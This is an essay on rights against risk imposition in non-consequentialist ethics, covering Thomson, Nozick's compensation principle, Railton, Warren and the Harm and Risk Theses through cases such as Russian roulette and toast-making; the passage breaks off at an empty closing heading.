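# Rights against risk imposition in non-consequentialist ethics

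## Rights, duties and acts that only probably harm

The ethics of risk imposition concerns exposing other people to a chance of harm. Almost everyone does this daily, for example by driving through a town or heating a house with coal. Consequentialists, who judge acts by how good or bad their results are, have a standard way of assessing such acts. Non-consequentialists hold that rights and duties also determine what a person may do. Their theories clearly forbid killing and injuring, other things being equal, but are much less clear about acts that only might kill or injure. Some philosophers doubt that any theory of rights can deal with risk at all. McCarthy (1997), in *Rights, Explanation, and Risks*, counts Robert Nozick, Peter Railton and Dennis McKerlie among them, though he thinks they are wrong.

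Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, attributes the gap to a division of labour. Moral philosophers have mostly written about acts whose morally relevant features are fixed and knowable. They have left uncertainty to decision theorists, who take the value of each outcome as given and work out what a rational person would choose.

### Claims, infringements and side constraints

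The kind of right that matters most here is a claim, which is a right against someone. According to the *Rights* entry of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, A has a claim that B do something if and only if B has a duty to A to do it, where "doing something" can also mean refraining. An employee has a claim against her employer to her wages. A child has a claim against every other person that they not abuse him, and this claim doesn't depend on a contract. You have a privilege to do something, such as pick up a shell on a beach, if you have no duty not to do it. If your neighbour has a claim that you not light a bonfire, you have no privilege to light one.

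A claim is distinctive because the corresponding duty is owed to a particular person. A rich person who gives nothing to charity may act wrongly, but the duty to give was not owed to any particular poor person. Someone who breaks a duty owed to a particular person wrongs that person, and normally has to apologise and make good the loss. So philosophers can agree on whether a dangerous act is wrong but disagree on whether it wrongs the person it endangers.

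Acting against a right is not always wrong. Judith Jarvis Thomson supplied terms for this distinction in *Some Ruminations on Rights* (1977). To infringe a right is to act against it, and to violate a right is to infringe it wrongly. In her example, a child will soon die without a drug, and the only supply within reach is yours, in a locked box on your back porch while you are out of town. Strangers who break open the box and give the child the drug infringe your property rights but, on her view, do not violate them.

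Thomson considers two objections to this description. The first is that the break-in is wrong but excusable. But then a bystander could truthfully tell the strangers that they ought not to go ahead, and it seems plainly false that they ought not to. They also have no excuse such as panic or provocation, since they may act calmly after weighing everything up. The second objection is that you never had a right covering this case, only a right that people leave your box alone when no child needs what is in it. Thomson answers that the strangers must afterwards at least offer to pay towards the box and the drug, and it is hard to see why they would owe you anything if you had no right that they leave both alone.

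Specificationists defend the second reply and build all the exceptions into the right itself. Critics usually object that this leaves the debt unexplained, that nobody could write the full list of exceptions, and that rights defined this way could only summarise a moral verdict, never help anyone reach one. This last objection seems a serious problem for risk, where the whole difficulty is finding out what the verdicts should be.

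An absolute right is one that nobody can ever permissibly infringe, so every infringement of it is a violation. Your right over the drug is clearly not absolute. Your right not to be killed is far more "stringent", in Thomson's term, because the strangers would not be permitted to kill you to save the child. Philosophers dispute whether even that right is absolute. Alan Gewirth defended an absolute right of innocent people not to become the intended victims of a homicidal project, and critics ask whether it would still hold if one killing could save a billion lives. The dispute matters for a right against risk because, if all rights are absolute, any act that infringes such a right is forbidden. If some rights can permissibly be infringed for good enough reasons, people might have a right against risk that others are quite often permitted to infringe.

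A side constraint, a term from Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), is a limit on what one may do to others that holds even when crossing it would bring about more good or fewer crossings. Thomson illustrates the point with a villain who threatens to kill five people unless you kill Charles. Killing Charles would result in fewer deaths and fewer infringements of the right not to be killed, so even someone who aims to minimise infringements as well as deaths would conclude that you should kill him. Most people think you may not. A side constraint against killing restricts your own actions rather than giving you the goal of minimising killings overall. Such a constraint is easily confused with an absolute one, but it need not be absolute. Nozick left open whether side constraints may be violated to avoid "catastrophic moral horror".

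### Why the sum is easy and the prohibition is not

Risk poses no formal problem for a theory that ranks acts by their expected outcomes. Professional risk analysts often measure a risk by multiplying the probability of a bad event by its severity. Hansson gives a choice between a 0.001 probability of an event that would kill 50 people and a 0.1 probability of an event that would kill one.

- 0.001 × 50 = 0.05 expected deaths
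- 0.1 × 1 = 0.1 expected deaths

The option that could kill 50 people comes out better, because its expected harm is half as large. The calculation needs no new moral principle, because it multiplies the value the theory already assigns to a death by the probability of that death. The same method works for one person facing different harms. In McCarthy's illustration, a 0.1 probability of a ten-unit harm leaves someone as badly off in prospect as a 0.01 probability of a hundred-unit harm, or the certainty of a one-unit harm.

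Hansson thinks the method often gives the wrong answers. If compulsory seat belts cut expected road deaths in a region from 400 a year to 300, about 100 people a year will live who would otherwise have died, because chance evens out over so many accidents. There is no such assurance for a single decision about a rare event. The method also takes no account of who bears the risk. Suppose gas is leaking in a chemical factory. A repairman could stop the leak, but would have a 0.9 probability of dying in an explosion just afterwards. Otherwise the factory must vent the gas, which gives each of 10,000 people nearby a 0.001 probability of death. The expected deaths are 0.9 against 10, so the method favours sending in the repairman. Hansson thinks a rational person might refuse to do so, because it would be unfair to one individual and infringe that individual's rights.

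That is the sort of protection a rights theory exists to provide, but "do not kill" contains no quantity that could be multiplied by a probability. Hansson calls this the causal dilution problem, which is how to get from a theory's verdicts on acts with known results to its verdicts on acts with several possible results. A rights theorist could assign a number to each infringement and discount it by its probability. But if the theorist then simply tries to keep the total low, this is the same reasoning that recommended killing Charles. Something else has to be added to the prohibition, and it is not obvious what.

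### Roulette, low-risk roulette and toast

Three cases, all of which Martin Smith, in *Probability, Normalcy and the Right Against Risk Imposition*, discusses, give a theory something definite to explain.

In *Russian roulette*, A puts one bullet in a six-chamber revolver, spins the cylinder, aims at B's head and pulls the trigger. B has a one in six chance of being killed, but the chamber is empty and B sleeps throughout. This is a pure risk imposition because A exposes B to a chance of harm, the harm does not happen, and B suffers no fear or disruption.

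Nobody doubts that A acted wrongly. Smith argues that the act also looks like an infringement of B's rights, because no amount of pleasure, for A or for an audience, could justify it. B or a passer-by could permissibly have used even extreme force to stop it, and punishing A would be legitimate unless he had a strong reason or an excuse. Smith treats these points as good but not conclusive evidence that the act infringes a right.

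In *low-risk roulette*, A picks one revolver at random from 100,000, only one of which holds a bullet, and then does everything as before. With six chambers in each gun, the chance that B dies is one in 600,000. On the ordinary view, the act may be less bad than standard roulette, but A's enjoyment still cannot justify it, and other people may still use force to prevent it. Smith is also inclined to think, a little more tentatively, that extreme force and severe punishment could still be warranted.

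In *Toast*, A makes toast, which has some chance of starting a fire that kills B, who lives next door. Smith estimates this chance at around one in billions. The relevant risk is only that of a fire caused by A's toast-making, since B might die in a fire anyway. A may make toast even if the only benefit is a small pleasure, and it would be wrong to break his fingers to stop him or to have him punished for it.

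Each verdict is easy to explain alone, but together they are hard to explain because they do not follow the probabilities. The two games of roulette differ in danger by a factor of 100,000 and get the same kind of condemnation. Low-risk roulette and toast get opposite verdicts, even though their probabilities could be made equal. If the chance of a fatal fire is one in a billion, roulette with about 167 million revolvers would match it. In McCarthy's version, the probabilities are equal from the start. A man takes a Sunday drive for pleasure and so imposes a one-in-a-million risk of death on Jones, who lives near the road. He would get just as much pleasure from playing roulette on Jones with one bullet in a million chambers. Many people would permit the drive and forbid the game. Anyone who counts only expected deaths and pleasure must treat the two alike, so the theory that formally handles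 risk with ease also has trouble with these cases.

A theorist could reject one of these judgements. McCarthy allows that a theory that elegantly explains most of our judgements might show that a few of the others come from bias. But the judgements about ordinary roulette and toast are about as firm as any in ethics, and the one about low-risk roulette, though less secure, is widely shared. A theorist who rejects that last judgement should explain why it seemed right.

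### Probability as frequency and as evidence

The statement that the chance was one in six can describe a frequency, meaning that the gun would fire about one time in six if A played the game over and over. It can also describe evidence, meaning that what A knows supports to that degree the belief that the gun will fire. The two numbers agree in simple cases but differ when somebody knows more. A bystander who sees the bullet come to rest in a different chamber has evidence that the gun will not fire, although the frequency for games of this kind is still one in six. They can also differ because of a fact A doesn't know. A hidden fault in A's wiring puts his toaster into a class of toasters that start fires more often, but it doesn't change his evidence.

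Frequencies describe classes of acts or people, so it is awkward to treat them as facts about an individual. In *Risk and Rights*, Steigleder (2012) reports an argument of this sort from the legal philosopher Stephen Perry. If about 25% of men who breathe a certain dose of a toxin at work develop a severe lung disease, it does not follow that each worker has a 25% risk. If the world is deterministic, each man either has the bodily traits that let the toxin cause the disease or lacks them, and the 25% describes how common those traits are in the group. Smith prefers the evidential reading, on which the probability of harm depends on the evidence that the act has taken place. He concedes that this probability can vary with how much the description of the act includes.

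### The choice for a theory of rights

Steigleder describes a dilemma. If people have a right not to be harmed by others, it seems natural that they also have a right not to be exposed by others to the risk of harm. An unqualified right of this kind would have quite implausible consequences in a technological society, yet no one who takes rights seriously can treat endangering people as generally unobjectionable.

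On one view, people have claims only against acts that actually do harm. Thomson (1990), in *The Realm of Rights*, accepts a claim against being harmed and, without appealing to any further claim, explains why it is wrong to play Russian roulette on a sleeping person. Awkwardly, this implies that if the sleeper is unharmed, the man who pulled the trigger infringed none of the sleeper's claims.

The theorist can instead extend the claim to every act that might do harm, as McCarthy does. This covers the case of the sleeper, but it also covers making toast, so either making toast is forbidden or wanting toast is enough to outweigh somebody's right.

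The remaining possibility is to recognise a claim only against risks above some threshold. Hansson objects that nothing in a theory of rights determines what the threshold should be, and that A can bring his game of roulette below any threshold by adding more empty revolvers.

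## Nozick on how natural rights apply to risky acts

Before Hansson, Nozick (1974) had objected in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* that nothing in a theory of rights fixes a threshold for risk, although he defended such a theory himself. He starts from natural rights, which people have whether or not there is a government. Following John Locke, he imagines a state of nature, in which there is no government and individuals may enforce their own rights. His fourth chapter is largely about risk, and his argument for the state depends on it.

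### Why the minimal state depends on risk

Nozick wants to show that a minimal state could arise without violating anyone's rights. Such a state protects people against force, theft and fraud, enforces contracts, and does little else. He imagines people in the state of nature paying private agencies to protect them, until one agency dominates its territory. A few people, called independents, join no agency and punish wrongdoers themselves. The dominant agency must stop them to gain the near-monopoly on force that would make it a state, but stopping them seems to violate their rights.

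The agency could wait, and act only against independents who turn out to have punished the wrong person, but Nozick objects that by then its client may be badly injured or dead. Surely, he thinks, some probability of a mistake short of certainty is high enough to justify stopping the independent first. The independent can reply that the client is guilty, that punishing the guilty violates nobody's rights, and that it isn't his fault if the agency doesn't know the facts.

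The agency can overrule him only if it has a right to stop an act that merely might wrong its client. Nozick holds that an agency has only the rights its clients had as individuals and transferred to it, so it cannot create this right for itself. Nozick therefore has to explain what one individual may do about another's risky act.

### Crossing a boundary and paying for it

Nozick pictures a person's rights as a boundary around an area of moral space. Others may cross the boundary with her consent, and Nozick asks whether they may also cross it without her consent if they compensate her. Compensation is full if it leaves her no worse off than she would have been without the crossing, assuming she takes reasonable steps to limit her loss.

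Nozick has two main reasons for opposing a general policy of letting people cross others' boundaries without consent as long as they pay compensation. One is that the person who crosses gets all the gains from the exchange. Suppose you would pay up to $100 to use my field and I would accept anything from $60. If we bargain, we will settle on a price in between and both gain. If you may simply use the field and pay full compensation, you pay $60 and keep the whole $40 gain. Nozick sees no reason why all of it should go to the party who didn't ask.

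His other reason is fear. A man who hears that someone slipped, broke an arm and collected $2,000 may think the money was worth the injury. If you tell the same man that you may break his arm next month and will pay him $2,000 if you do, he will spend the month afraid. If assault were allowed as long as the attacker paid compensation, many people who were never assaulted would still feel this fear. No particular attacker would have caused it, so nobody would owe them anything for it. Nozick thinks this uncompensated fear gives the public a legitimate interest in prohibiting assault outright. Not every boundary crossing causes such fear. If you know that someone may take your car for a while and will compensate you fully, you don't spend the month afraid.

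Nozick asks whether his argument is too utilitarian, since it justifies forbidding one person's act because of the effects of generally permitting such acts. He also concedes that if people who grew up among random assaults learned to tolerate them, his explanation would not be very deep.

The argument from fear has a more specific weakness as a theory of risk, since a low enough probability may remove the fear. The argument gives a good reason to forbid ordinary Russian roulette but a much weaker one to forbid low-risk roulette, because people might reasonably not worry about so small a chance. Nozick relies on something other than fear when he returns to the independents. He imagines one who decides who is guilty by consulting tea leaves, but only once every ten years. This would not frighten society at large, yet Nozick is sure that others may stop him. It seems that the danger itself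 must justify the prohibition, and the argument from fear doesn't establish how much danger is enough.

A ban on all crossings without consent would be too strict, because people would risk punishment even for pure accidents. Sometimes nobody can get consent, because the agent knows that his act may injure someone but cannot find out whom. In other cases, finding and asking the likely victims would take more time and money than the act is worth. Most everyday risks are like this. A driver, for example, cannot negotiate beforehand with every pedestrian he might hit. Nozick therefore allows some crossings without prior consent if the agent compensates the victims afterward, though he admits that he has no precise principle for how many to allow.

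### The missing line

He then asks how small a probability of a rights-violating harm has to be before imposing it is no longer itself a violation. There might be one cut-off for all harms, or a lower cut-off for worse harms. A neat way to do the latter is to set a fixed amount of expected harm, *v*. An act with probability *p* of causing a harm of size *H* would then violate the victim's rights whenever

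*p* × *H* ≥ *v*.

Choosing *v* is difficult because natural-rights theorists traditionally hold that stealing even a penny or a pin violates a right. The obvious choice for *v*, the smallest harm that violates a right when it is certain to happen, would therefore be tiny. Suppose, for illustration, that we value a death at $10 million and set *v* at one penny. Any act with at least a one in a billion chance of killing someone would then violate that person's rights. McCarthy's Sunday drive, with its one in a million chance of killing Jones, would exceed that limit a thousandfold. If taking anything at all violates a right, there is no smallest harm, and *v* shrinks towards zero. Nozick concludes that it is hard to imagine a principled way for the natural-rights tradition to draw the line.

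This is worse than ordinary vagueness. Most people can live with a vague boundary between tall and short men, but the theory is supposed to set an exact boundary on what people may do, and it provides no way to locate that boundary even roughly.

In a footnote, Nozick suggests that the question may be badly posed. Probability varies continuously, so any cut-off between zero and one is likely to look arbitrary. A better theory might begin from some consideration "perpendicular" to probability. It might use that consideration to set a cut-off, or it might have no cut-off and sometimes forbid an act while permitting another with greater expected harm. The ordinary verdicts on roulette and toast seem to call for a theory of the second kind. Nozick says that no satisfactory theory of either kind exists, and he doesn't offer one.

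### Prohibit, pay the victims, or pay everyone exposed

Without a line, Nozick lists three ways to treat an act that might cross someone's boundary:

- Prohibit and punish it, even if the agent pays for any crossing or no crossing occurs.
- Permit it if the agent compensates the people whose boundaries he actually crosses.
- Permit it if the agent compensates everyone he exposes to the risk, whether or not he crosses their boundaries.

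Prohibiting risky acts gives the most protection but restricts people who would never have hurt anyone. Because so many acts add to somebody's risk, frequent prohibition would mostly eliminate the presumption that people may do what they like so long as they don't harm others.

A rule of paying actual victims is much easier to run, because most risky acts end without a claim. It works badly for death, since money paid to an estate does nothing for the person who died. Nozick's partial remedy is to let people sell their future claims while they are alive. If a driver's act gives you a one in a million chance of a $10 million payment to your estate, a company might buy that claim from you for a little under $10. You would benefit now and might accept the arrangement as reasonable beforehand, although it would still not compensate you for dying. Another problem is that some agents have no money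 or insurance to pay with. A risk to everybody at once would be a worse problem, because there might be nobody left to pay or be paid.

Paying everyone exposed to a risk would be fairer, and workers already get something similar when dangerous jobs pay higher wages. Nozick says this approach is plausible if imposing the risk is already a boundary crossing, perhaps because the exposed person knows about it and is afraid. The main objection is that it would be enormously expensive to work out who had exposed whom to what, price each exposure and transfer the money.

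Nozick considers a cheaper scheme, taken from the legal philosopher Charles Fried, in which people allow others to impose "normal" risks of death on them and in return may impose such risks on others. He thinks this involves constant minor unfairness and some major unfairness. A child killed by a driver never had a comparable benefit from the arrangement, and it doesn't help much that the driver faced the same risk in his own childhood.

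Compensating people for exposure to risk and compensating only those who are harmed are similar in financial terms. People who receive small payments for exposure can pool them to pay whoever gets hurt, and people with possible claims can sell them in advance. But the schemes differ when someone plays Russian roulette on a sleeping person who survives unharmed. If the player owes money only when he hits someone, he owes her nothing, and the scheme does not treat his act as a wrong to her. If he owes money for the exposure, she has a complaint even though she slept through it. Nozick's list leaves open which description is correct, which is the question a right against risk is meant to settle.

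### The principle of compensation

Nozick then considers people who could not pay for the damage their risky acts might cause. His example is an epileptic who wants to drive. Any particular epileptic might drive for a lifetime and hurt nobody. Others cannot tell in advance which drivers will be harmless, but Nozick asks why the epileptic should bear the full burden of that uncertainty. In a society built around the car, a ban seriously disadvantages him, and alternatives such as taxis cost money. So Nozick proposes that the people the ban makes safer should compensate him.

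Unlike the earlier schemes, which compensate people for danger, this one compensates a dangerous person for a prohibition. As a general rule, this would plainly go too far. You don't owe anything to a man you stop from playing Russian roulette on you. Nor do a factory's neighbours owe the owner his lost profits when they stop him from using an efficient but dangerous process.

Nozick first tries limiting the principle of compensation to important activities that almost everyone engages in, such as driving. But the same act can be described in many ways. Roulette is a dangerous way of having fun, the factory process is a dangerous way of earning a living, and nearly everyone has fun and earns a living. He therefore considers the effect of the ban instead of the type of activity. On this version of the principle, people who forbid acts that only might harm others must compensate anyone whom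 the ban disadvantages relative to the normal situation. A manufacturer who loses his most profitable process but has other good ones is not disadvantaged in this sense, but one with no other way to earn a living might be. A man who can enjoy nothing in life except playing roulette on others with a gun of 100,000 chambers might also be disadvantaged, though Nozick calls this example extravagant.

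Nozick argues that you may have a right to forbid a risky act only on condition that you compensate the person you stop, and a conditional right like this is not contradictory. This is his answer to a possible objection that requiring compensation is incoherent, because either you have a right to forbid the act and owe nothing, or you have no such right and should not forbid it.

Nozick also explains why the payment can be small. If I buy bread from you, I am better off than if you had never existed, but if I pay you not to endanger me, I get only what I would have had without you. Nozick calls the second kind of trade unproductive and compares it with paying a blackmailer. The epileptic therefore cannot demand whatever frightened neighbours would pay him to stay at home. They owe him compensation only for the disadvantage the ban causes him, so he may end up worse off than before the ban.

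Nozick uses the principle of compensation to complete his argument for the state. The dominant agency may forbid independents to use unreliable procedures on its clients, but the ban leaves the independents less able to defend themselves. The agency must therefore offer them protection against its clients, sometimes below the usual price. Nearly everyone in the territory is then protected. Nozick admits that he is not completely comfortable relying on a principle whose details he has not worked out.

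### Prices, small risks and normal lives

If others may cross a right as long as they pay compensation, the right seems only to set a price. The legal theorist Randy Barnett raised this objection in 1977, arguing that an agreed price makes an exchange permissible, whereas compensation only repairs a wrong and cannot make an aggression permissible.

This objection is unfair to the chapter as a whole. Nozick argues at length against letting people cross boundaries at will and pay afterwards, partly because doing so uses people as means. Owing compensation also doesn't show that the victim had no right, as Thomson's case of the locked box illustrates. But in that case the child's life justifies the taking, and the payment settles what is still owed, whereas in Nozick's conditional permissions the payment is part of what makes the act permissible. That resembles a sale to which the seller has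 not agreed. Warren (2026), in *The Background, Failure, and Aftermath of Nozick’s Attempt to Justify the State*, points out that Nozick still counts the agency as having respected the rights of an independent who refuses its offer. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that consent is what makes crossing a boundary permissible.

A separate problem is that many acts may each be too unlikely to harm you to cause alarm, but together put you in real danger. Nozick thinks people could justifiably prohibit the combined risk, but that banning every act that contributes to it would be needlessly strict, so somebody has to choose which acts to allow. He suggests that a society might allow mining and railways because they are valuable, and forbid an equally risky game of compulsory roulette because it isn't valuable enough.

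That is a sensible way to choose, but nobody in the state of nature has the right to make the choice, so no agency can acquire that right from its clients. The risk-takers could agree among themselves to limit their numbers, perhaps by lottery, but each would do better by staying out of the agreement and letting the others cut back. H. L. A. Hart's principle of fairness, on which people who benefit from others' restraint owe similar restraint in return, would solve this, but Nozick rejects it. If your neighbours set up a public address system and take turns providing the entertainment, he says, you don't owe them a day of your time merely because you sometimes enjoyed listening. So he has no answer to accumulated risk that uses only the rights he recognises. This problem also affects his main argument, because he expects a large number of independents to create this kind of danger.

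The appeal to normal life has the weakest foundation. A person is supposed to have her natural rights whatever other people do, but whether a driving ban disadvantages her depends on how many others drive. In a town where few people own cars, banning an epileptic from driving might require no compensation. Nozick's remark about who should bear the burden of ignorance suggests that his real concern is fairness, which seems reasonable. But fairness compares one person's position with everyone else's, and his account of moral boundaries provides no standard for that comparison. He says that a deeper principle might be found to support his own, but he doesn't look for one.

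### Smoke and near misses

Railton (2003), in *Locke, Stock, and Peril*, an essay from the 1980s, argues that Lockean rights are too restrictive about pollution and may be too permissive about unwanted risks that never actually damage property. Although these rights are usually associated with a government that leaves business alone, he argues that applying them consistently to pollution would severely restrict what Lockeans have always regarded as an individual's own sphere of freedom.

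Asking what physically crosses a boundary reveals both faults. Smoke from a coal fire settles on a neighbour's roof and enters her lungs. If she has full rights over both, each particle that arrives without her consent is a crossing, however harmless. *Self-Ownership and the Conflation Problem* gives the example of pollution that falls to earth and carries a small risk of minor skin irritation. If people own their skin and that ownership protects them equally strongly against everything, nobody may light a fire without the consent of everyone it might affect. But if someone plays Russian roulette on a sleeper and the gun doesn't fire, nothing crosses the sleeper's boundary, so a strict Lockean has no obvious ground for her complaint. That she has a weaker case than a neighbour with a speck of soot is roughly the reverse of what most people think. Railton says this should particularly trouble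 anyone who regards Lockean rights as an expression of Kantian respect for persons.

Nozick's treatment of pollution avoids the strict result by bringing in costs and benefits. He says a society should permit a polluting activity if those who benefit would be willing to pay enough to compensate those who suffer. Airlines, and through them their passengers, should pay for soundproofing the houses near an airport and for any remaining loss in the houses' value. If a polluter costs each person in the United States twenty cents, no one will find it worth suing alone, so he suggests allowing lawyers to sue on behalf of the public. Under these practical proposals, whether aeroplanes may fly depends on whether the beneficiaries would pay enough compensation, even if a homeowner refuses consent.

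Railton thinks that such revisions generally create more problems than they solve and lose much of the original view's appeal. Another approach bases the right on the agent's fault. Lercher (2007), in *Are There Any Environmental Rights?*, derives a right against pollution partly from a right against negligent, reckless or intentional risk imposition. This would forbid the roulette player's act but allow a careful householder to keep a coal fire, so it fits the cases better than a ban on stray particles. But it assumes a right against some risks from the start, and we still need to decide how much danger makes an act negligent.

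### Whether Nozick gave up on absolute rights

Warren, who is sympathetic to anarchism, thinks the problem stems from Nozick's conception of a right. He distinguishes three conceptions of rights. If rights are absolute, only clear-headed and informed consent can make crossing them permissible. If they are absolute within bounds, there are a few exceptions, such as when consent is impossible to obtain (as with an unconscious patient), when catastrophe is imminent, or when one crossing is needed to avoid another. Restricted rights allow further exceptions in ordinary life. Warren argues that Nozick's principles about risk and compensation commit him to restricted rights, although most natural-rights libertarians hold one of the stricter views and Nozick himself seems to begin from side constraints.

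Warren seems to be right on this point. An independent with a doubtful method of finding the guilty does not pose an imminent catastrophe, and the agency could ask for his consent. But Nozick hardly concealed the move, since he asks near the start of the chapter why anyone should ever permit a boundary crossing without prior consent.

Warren thinks the consequences are severe. Nozick lets the agency forbid procedures that it knows to be dangerous or knows too little about. Warren quotes the economist and anarchist Murray Rothbard, who warned that once fear of "risky" activities can justify force, "the sky is the limit". The warning makes sense given Rothbard's view, in *Law, Property Rights, and Air Pollution*, that legal prohibitions are rules people may properly enforce by violence. On that view, each new kind of wrongful risk also permits new uses of violence. Warren adds that once ordinary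 considerations can override rights, rights become just another factor in a cost-benefit analysis.

That last step is too quick, because a right that is not absolute can still rule out most reasons for infringing it. Warren does show, however, that Nozick has no account of which reasons justify infringing a right in cases of risk. Without one, it is hard to say why the exceptions should stop at the minimal state.

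Warren reports several replies from Eric Mack, a libertarian philosopher who substantially agrees with Nozick. Mack says that Barnett begs the question when he objects that compensation cannot excuse a violation, because Nozick claims that the compensated act was never a violation. Mack also suggests that Nozick may begin the chapter by treating rights as liabilities, which others may cross if they compensate the holder, and then argue that in most situations they become boundaries, which others may not cross at all. On that reading, Nozick does not start with absolute rights and so cannot be abandoning them. Finally, Mack argues that the exceptions justify nothing beyond a state slightly larger than Nozick's, with a power to tax. Warren finds this limit at least as hard to defend as Nozick's own.

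Mack's reading makes the chapter more consistent and is probably its best defence. But it makes the boundary depend on fear, bargaining costs and the fair division of gains. Nozick uses these considerations to decide when payment is enough, and he says they don't yet give a definite answer.

A libertarian who wants to keep strict rights can instead follow Warren and stop looking for a threshold. Warren proposes that the victim's right of self-defence begins when someone initiates an aggressive action, which he deliberately declines to define by a probability. An armed robber who enters your house has initiated one, even if you aren't certain his gun is loaded, but a group of known robbers meeting for pizza has not, although the meeting may raise your chance of being robbed. The proposal handles the cases that defeat a threshold, because aiming a revolver at a sleeper's head is aggressive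 however many of the guns are empty, while making toast is not.

It does less well with people who endanger others without hostility. Warren concedes that it would not obviously cover drunk driving or dangerous scientific experiments. It also does not cover Nozick's epileptic, who threatens nobody and only wants to drive to work.

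## Thomson's case against a right not to be endangered

In Chapter 9 of *The Realm of Rights*, Thomson discusses the cases that Warren's test leaves out, in which people endanger others without hostility. She defends a claim against being harmed that covers even unforeseeable harm, but declines to add a claim against being put at risk.

### The Harm Thesis

Thomson argues earlier in the book that people have claims against bodily intrusion, which she calls trespass. If you hit a man with a log, you infringe such a claim whether or not you hurt him. Thomson thinks we cannot derive a claim against harm from this claim just because hitting people with logs often harms them. Suppose the man is standing beside the lever that rings the bells of a Baptist church, and will fall against it if you hit him. He has a claim that you not hit him, and hitting him would ring the bells, but he has no claim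 that you not ring them. You could press the lever yourself without wronging him.

Thomson does accept an inference in the other direction, the Means Principle for Claims. If someone has a claim that you not bring about a result, and a certain act of yours would bring it about, they also have a claim that you not do that act. A claim against being harmed therefore covers any act that would in fact cause the harm, however innocent it looks.

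Since the claim against harm doesn't follow from the claim against trespass, Thomson states it separately as the Harm Thesis: "We have claims against others that they not cause us harm." People can forfeit such a claim or lose it by consenting to the harm.

### Why B infringes a claim without fault

In *day's end*, B comes home at nine o'clock, as always, and flips the light switch in his hallway. This closes a circuit and, through a series of unpredictable coincidences, releases a small flash of lightning in the house next door, which badly burns A. The Harm Thesis implies that B infringed A's claim. Many people will resist this because B was not at fault, and it is natural to think that infringing a claim requires fault.

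Thomson replies that blameless infringements are familiar. For example, a manufacturer contracts to supply 100 widgets to each of two companies and then, through no fault of his own, can make only 100 in time. He cannot avoid infringing at least one company's claim.

Thomson's main argument depends on the objective "ought", which concerns what someone ought to do given all the facts, whether or not he knows them. If A has a claim that B not do something, then other things being equal B ought not to do it. In her example, Bloggs has a baby with a fever. After thinking as carefully as he can, he decides that it would be best to starve the baby, and it dies. A doctor might tell him that it wasn't his fault, but would add that he ought to have fed the baby aspirin dissolved in apple juice. If someone can fail to do what he ought without being at fault, the same is true when what he ought to do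 is something he owes another person.

Thomson also imagines people who know about the circuit speaking to B before he touches the switch. It would be weird for them to say that he will violate A's right if they tell him what they know, but not if they keep quiet. If B did know, flipping the switch would clearly infringe a claim of A's. Thomson asks how A could have a claim that B not culpably flip the switch unless A had a claim that B simply not flip it.

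That last argument is not convincing. You may have a claim that a colleague not lie to you without having a claim that he never tell you something false by mistake. The imagined warning is better evidence, because anyone who warned B would seem to be telling him about a reason he already had.

Even so, B's infringement has few of the usual consequences. He is not to blame, and Thomson says he need not compensate A afterwards, although in her case of the locked box the duty to compensate the owner was evidence that the owner had a right. The claim mainly affects what B ought to do beforehand. Saving five lives would justify giving A a very minor burn, but not one that seriously and permanently disabled him. If there were time, B also ought to ask A to release him from the claim.

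Three years before *The Realm of Rights* appeared, Thomson (1987) said in *Causality and Rights* that nobody thinks causing harm entails infringing a right. In her example, a man throws a brick at B, who is waiting for a bus. The brick hits C, who is walking towards the bus stop, then bounces off him and destroys one of B's eyes. Thomson argued that C's walking there was one cause of the injury, but that C surely infringed no right of B's. The Harm Thesis seems to imply that he did. C and the man at the light switch seem too alike to judge differently, and some readers will trust her earlier judgement more. Mooney (1992), reviewing the book, complains that Thomson's reliance on widely shared judgements makes it hard to reach conclusions where intuition fails. Whether the man at the light switch infringes a claim seems to be a question of that kind.

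### The log in the highway

Thomson next considers D, who is clearing his land and throws a log into the highway without caring where it lands. If C trips over it and breaks an arm, D infringes C's claim not to be harmed. In the case she calls *log (no harm)*, C sees the log in time and walks on. D still seems to have acted wrongly, but the Harm Thesis doesn't explain why.

The Risk Thesis might explain why D acted wrongly in imposing a risk of harm on C. It states, "We have claims against others that they not impose risks of harm on us." Thomson says that this thesis would help moral theorists if it were true, because they could say that D acted wrongly by infringing C's claim without sufficient justification.

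She considers an argument for it based on the idea of a disadvantage. To give someone an advantage is to make it probable that he will get something good. Its size is the increase in probability multiplied by how good the thing would be. A lottery ticket is an advantage, and you can be glad of the gift even after it loses. Putting someone at a disadvantage makes it probable that he will get something bad. People generally dislike this, and often prefer a certain bruise to a small chance of death. The argument then runs:

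1. People have claims not to be harmed.
2. Imposing a risk of harm on someone puts him at a disadvantage.
3. Putting someone at a disadvantage harms him.
4. So imposing a risk of harm on someone infringes a claim of his.

Thomson rejects the third step. If someone plays Russian roulette on a man who survives and never learns of it, she sees no reason to think the player harmed him. If he would have accepted a bruise to avoid the danger, that shows how much he wanted to avoid it, but it doesn't make the danger a harm. This seems a good reply to the argument from preference, though other philosophers give different reasons for counting risk as a harm.

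Thomson also worries that the Risk Thesis would create too many claims. C walks along the highway to work every morning, and E and F walk there sometimes. G was in Hong Kong that day, but he might have changed his plans, flown in and tripped over the log. Since the thesis covers every risk, however small, D would infringe a claim of everyone in the universe who could have reached the highway and tripped.

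Thomson says only that we might prefer a theory of rights that avoids this result. She readily accepts a surprising result in *day's end*, and a defender of the Risk Thesis could ask why this one is worse. One difference is that A was burned, while the log made no difference to G's life. But the defender can reply that G has a very weak claim, which D infringes only slightly, and Thomson gives no argument that claims cannot be that weak.

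### How high is high?

The obvious repair is the High-Risk Thesis, the view that people have claims only against high risks of harm. Thomson first objects by asking how high a risk must be to count as high. A defender of the thesis may want to count D's risk to C as high and his risk to E, F and G as not high, but needs a reason to draw the line there.

Her second objection is that such a risk often has no size. The size of a risk must depend on the gravity of the harm as well as its probability, since a one-in-ten chance of a bruise is very different from a one-in-ten chance of death. In Russian roulette, the player imposes a definite chance of one definite harm. But if C had tripped over the log, he might have bruised himself, broken an arm or broken his neck. Thomson concludes that the risk D imposed has no size, because there is no single harm that D risked causing.

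This second objection looks answerable. The theorist can multiply each possible harm by its own probability and add the results. Suppose, for illustration, that a bruise counts as 1 unit of harm, a broken arm as 100 and death as 100,000, and that the log gives C the following chances:

- bruise: 1/100 × 1 = 0.01
- broken arm: 1/1,000 × 100 = 0.1
- death: 1/100,000 × 100,000 = 1

The total is 1.11 units, although no single harm is the one that D risked. The calculation requires a common scale for different harms, and people may reasonably doubt that a precise one exists. But Thomson also needs some such scale when she multiplies a probability by a value to measure an advantage.

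Her first objection is harder to answer, because someone who knows that the total is 1.11 still doesn't know whether 1.11 is enough. Nozick faced the same difficulty, and later defenders of thresholds have tried to solve it.

### A wrong without a claim

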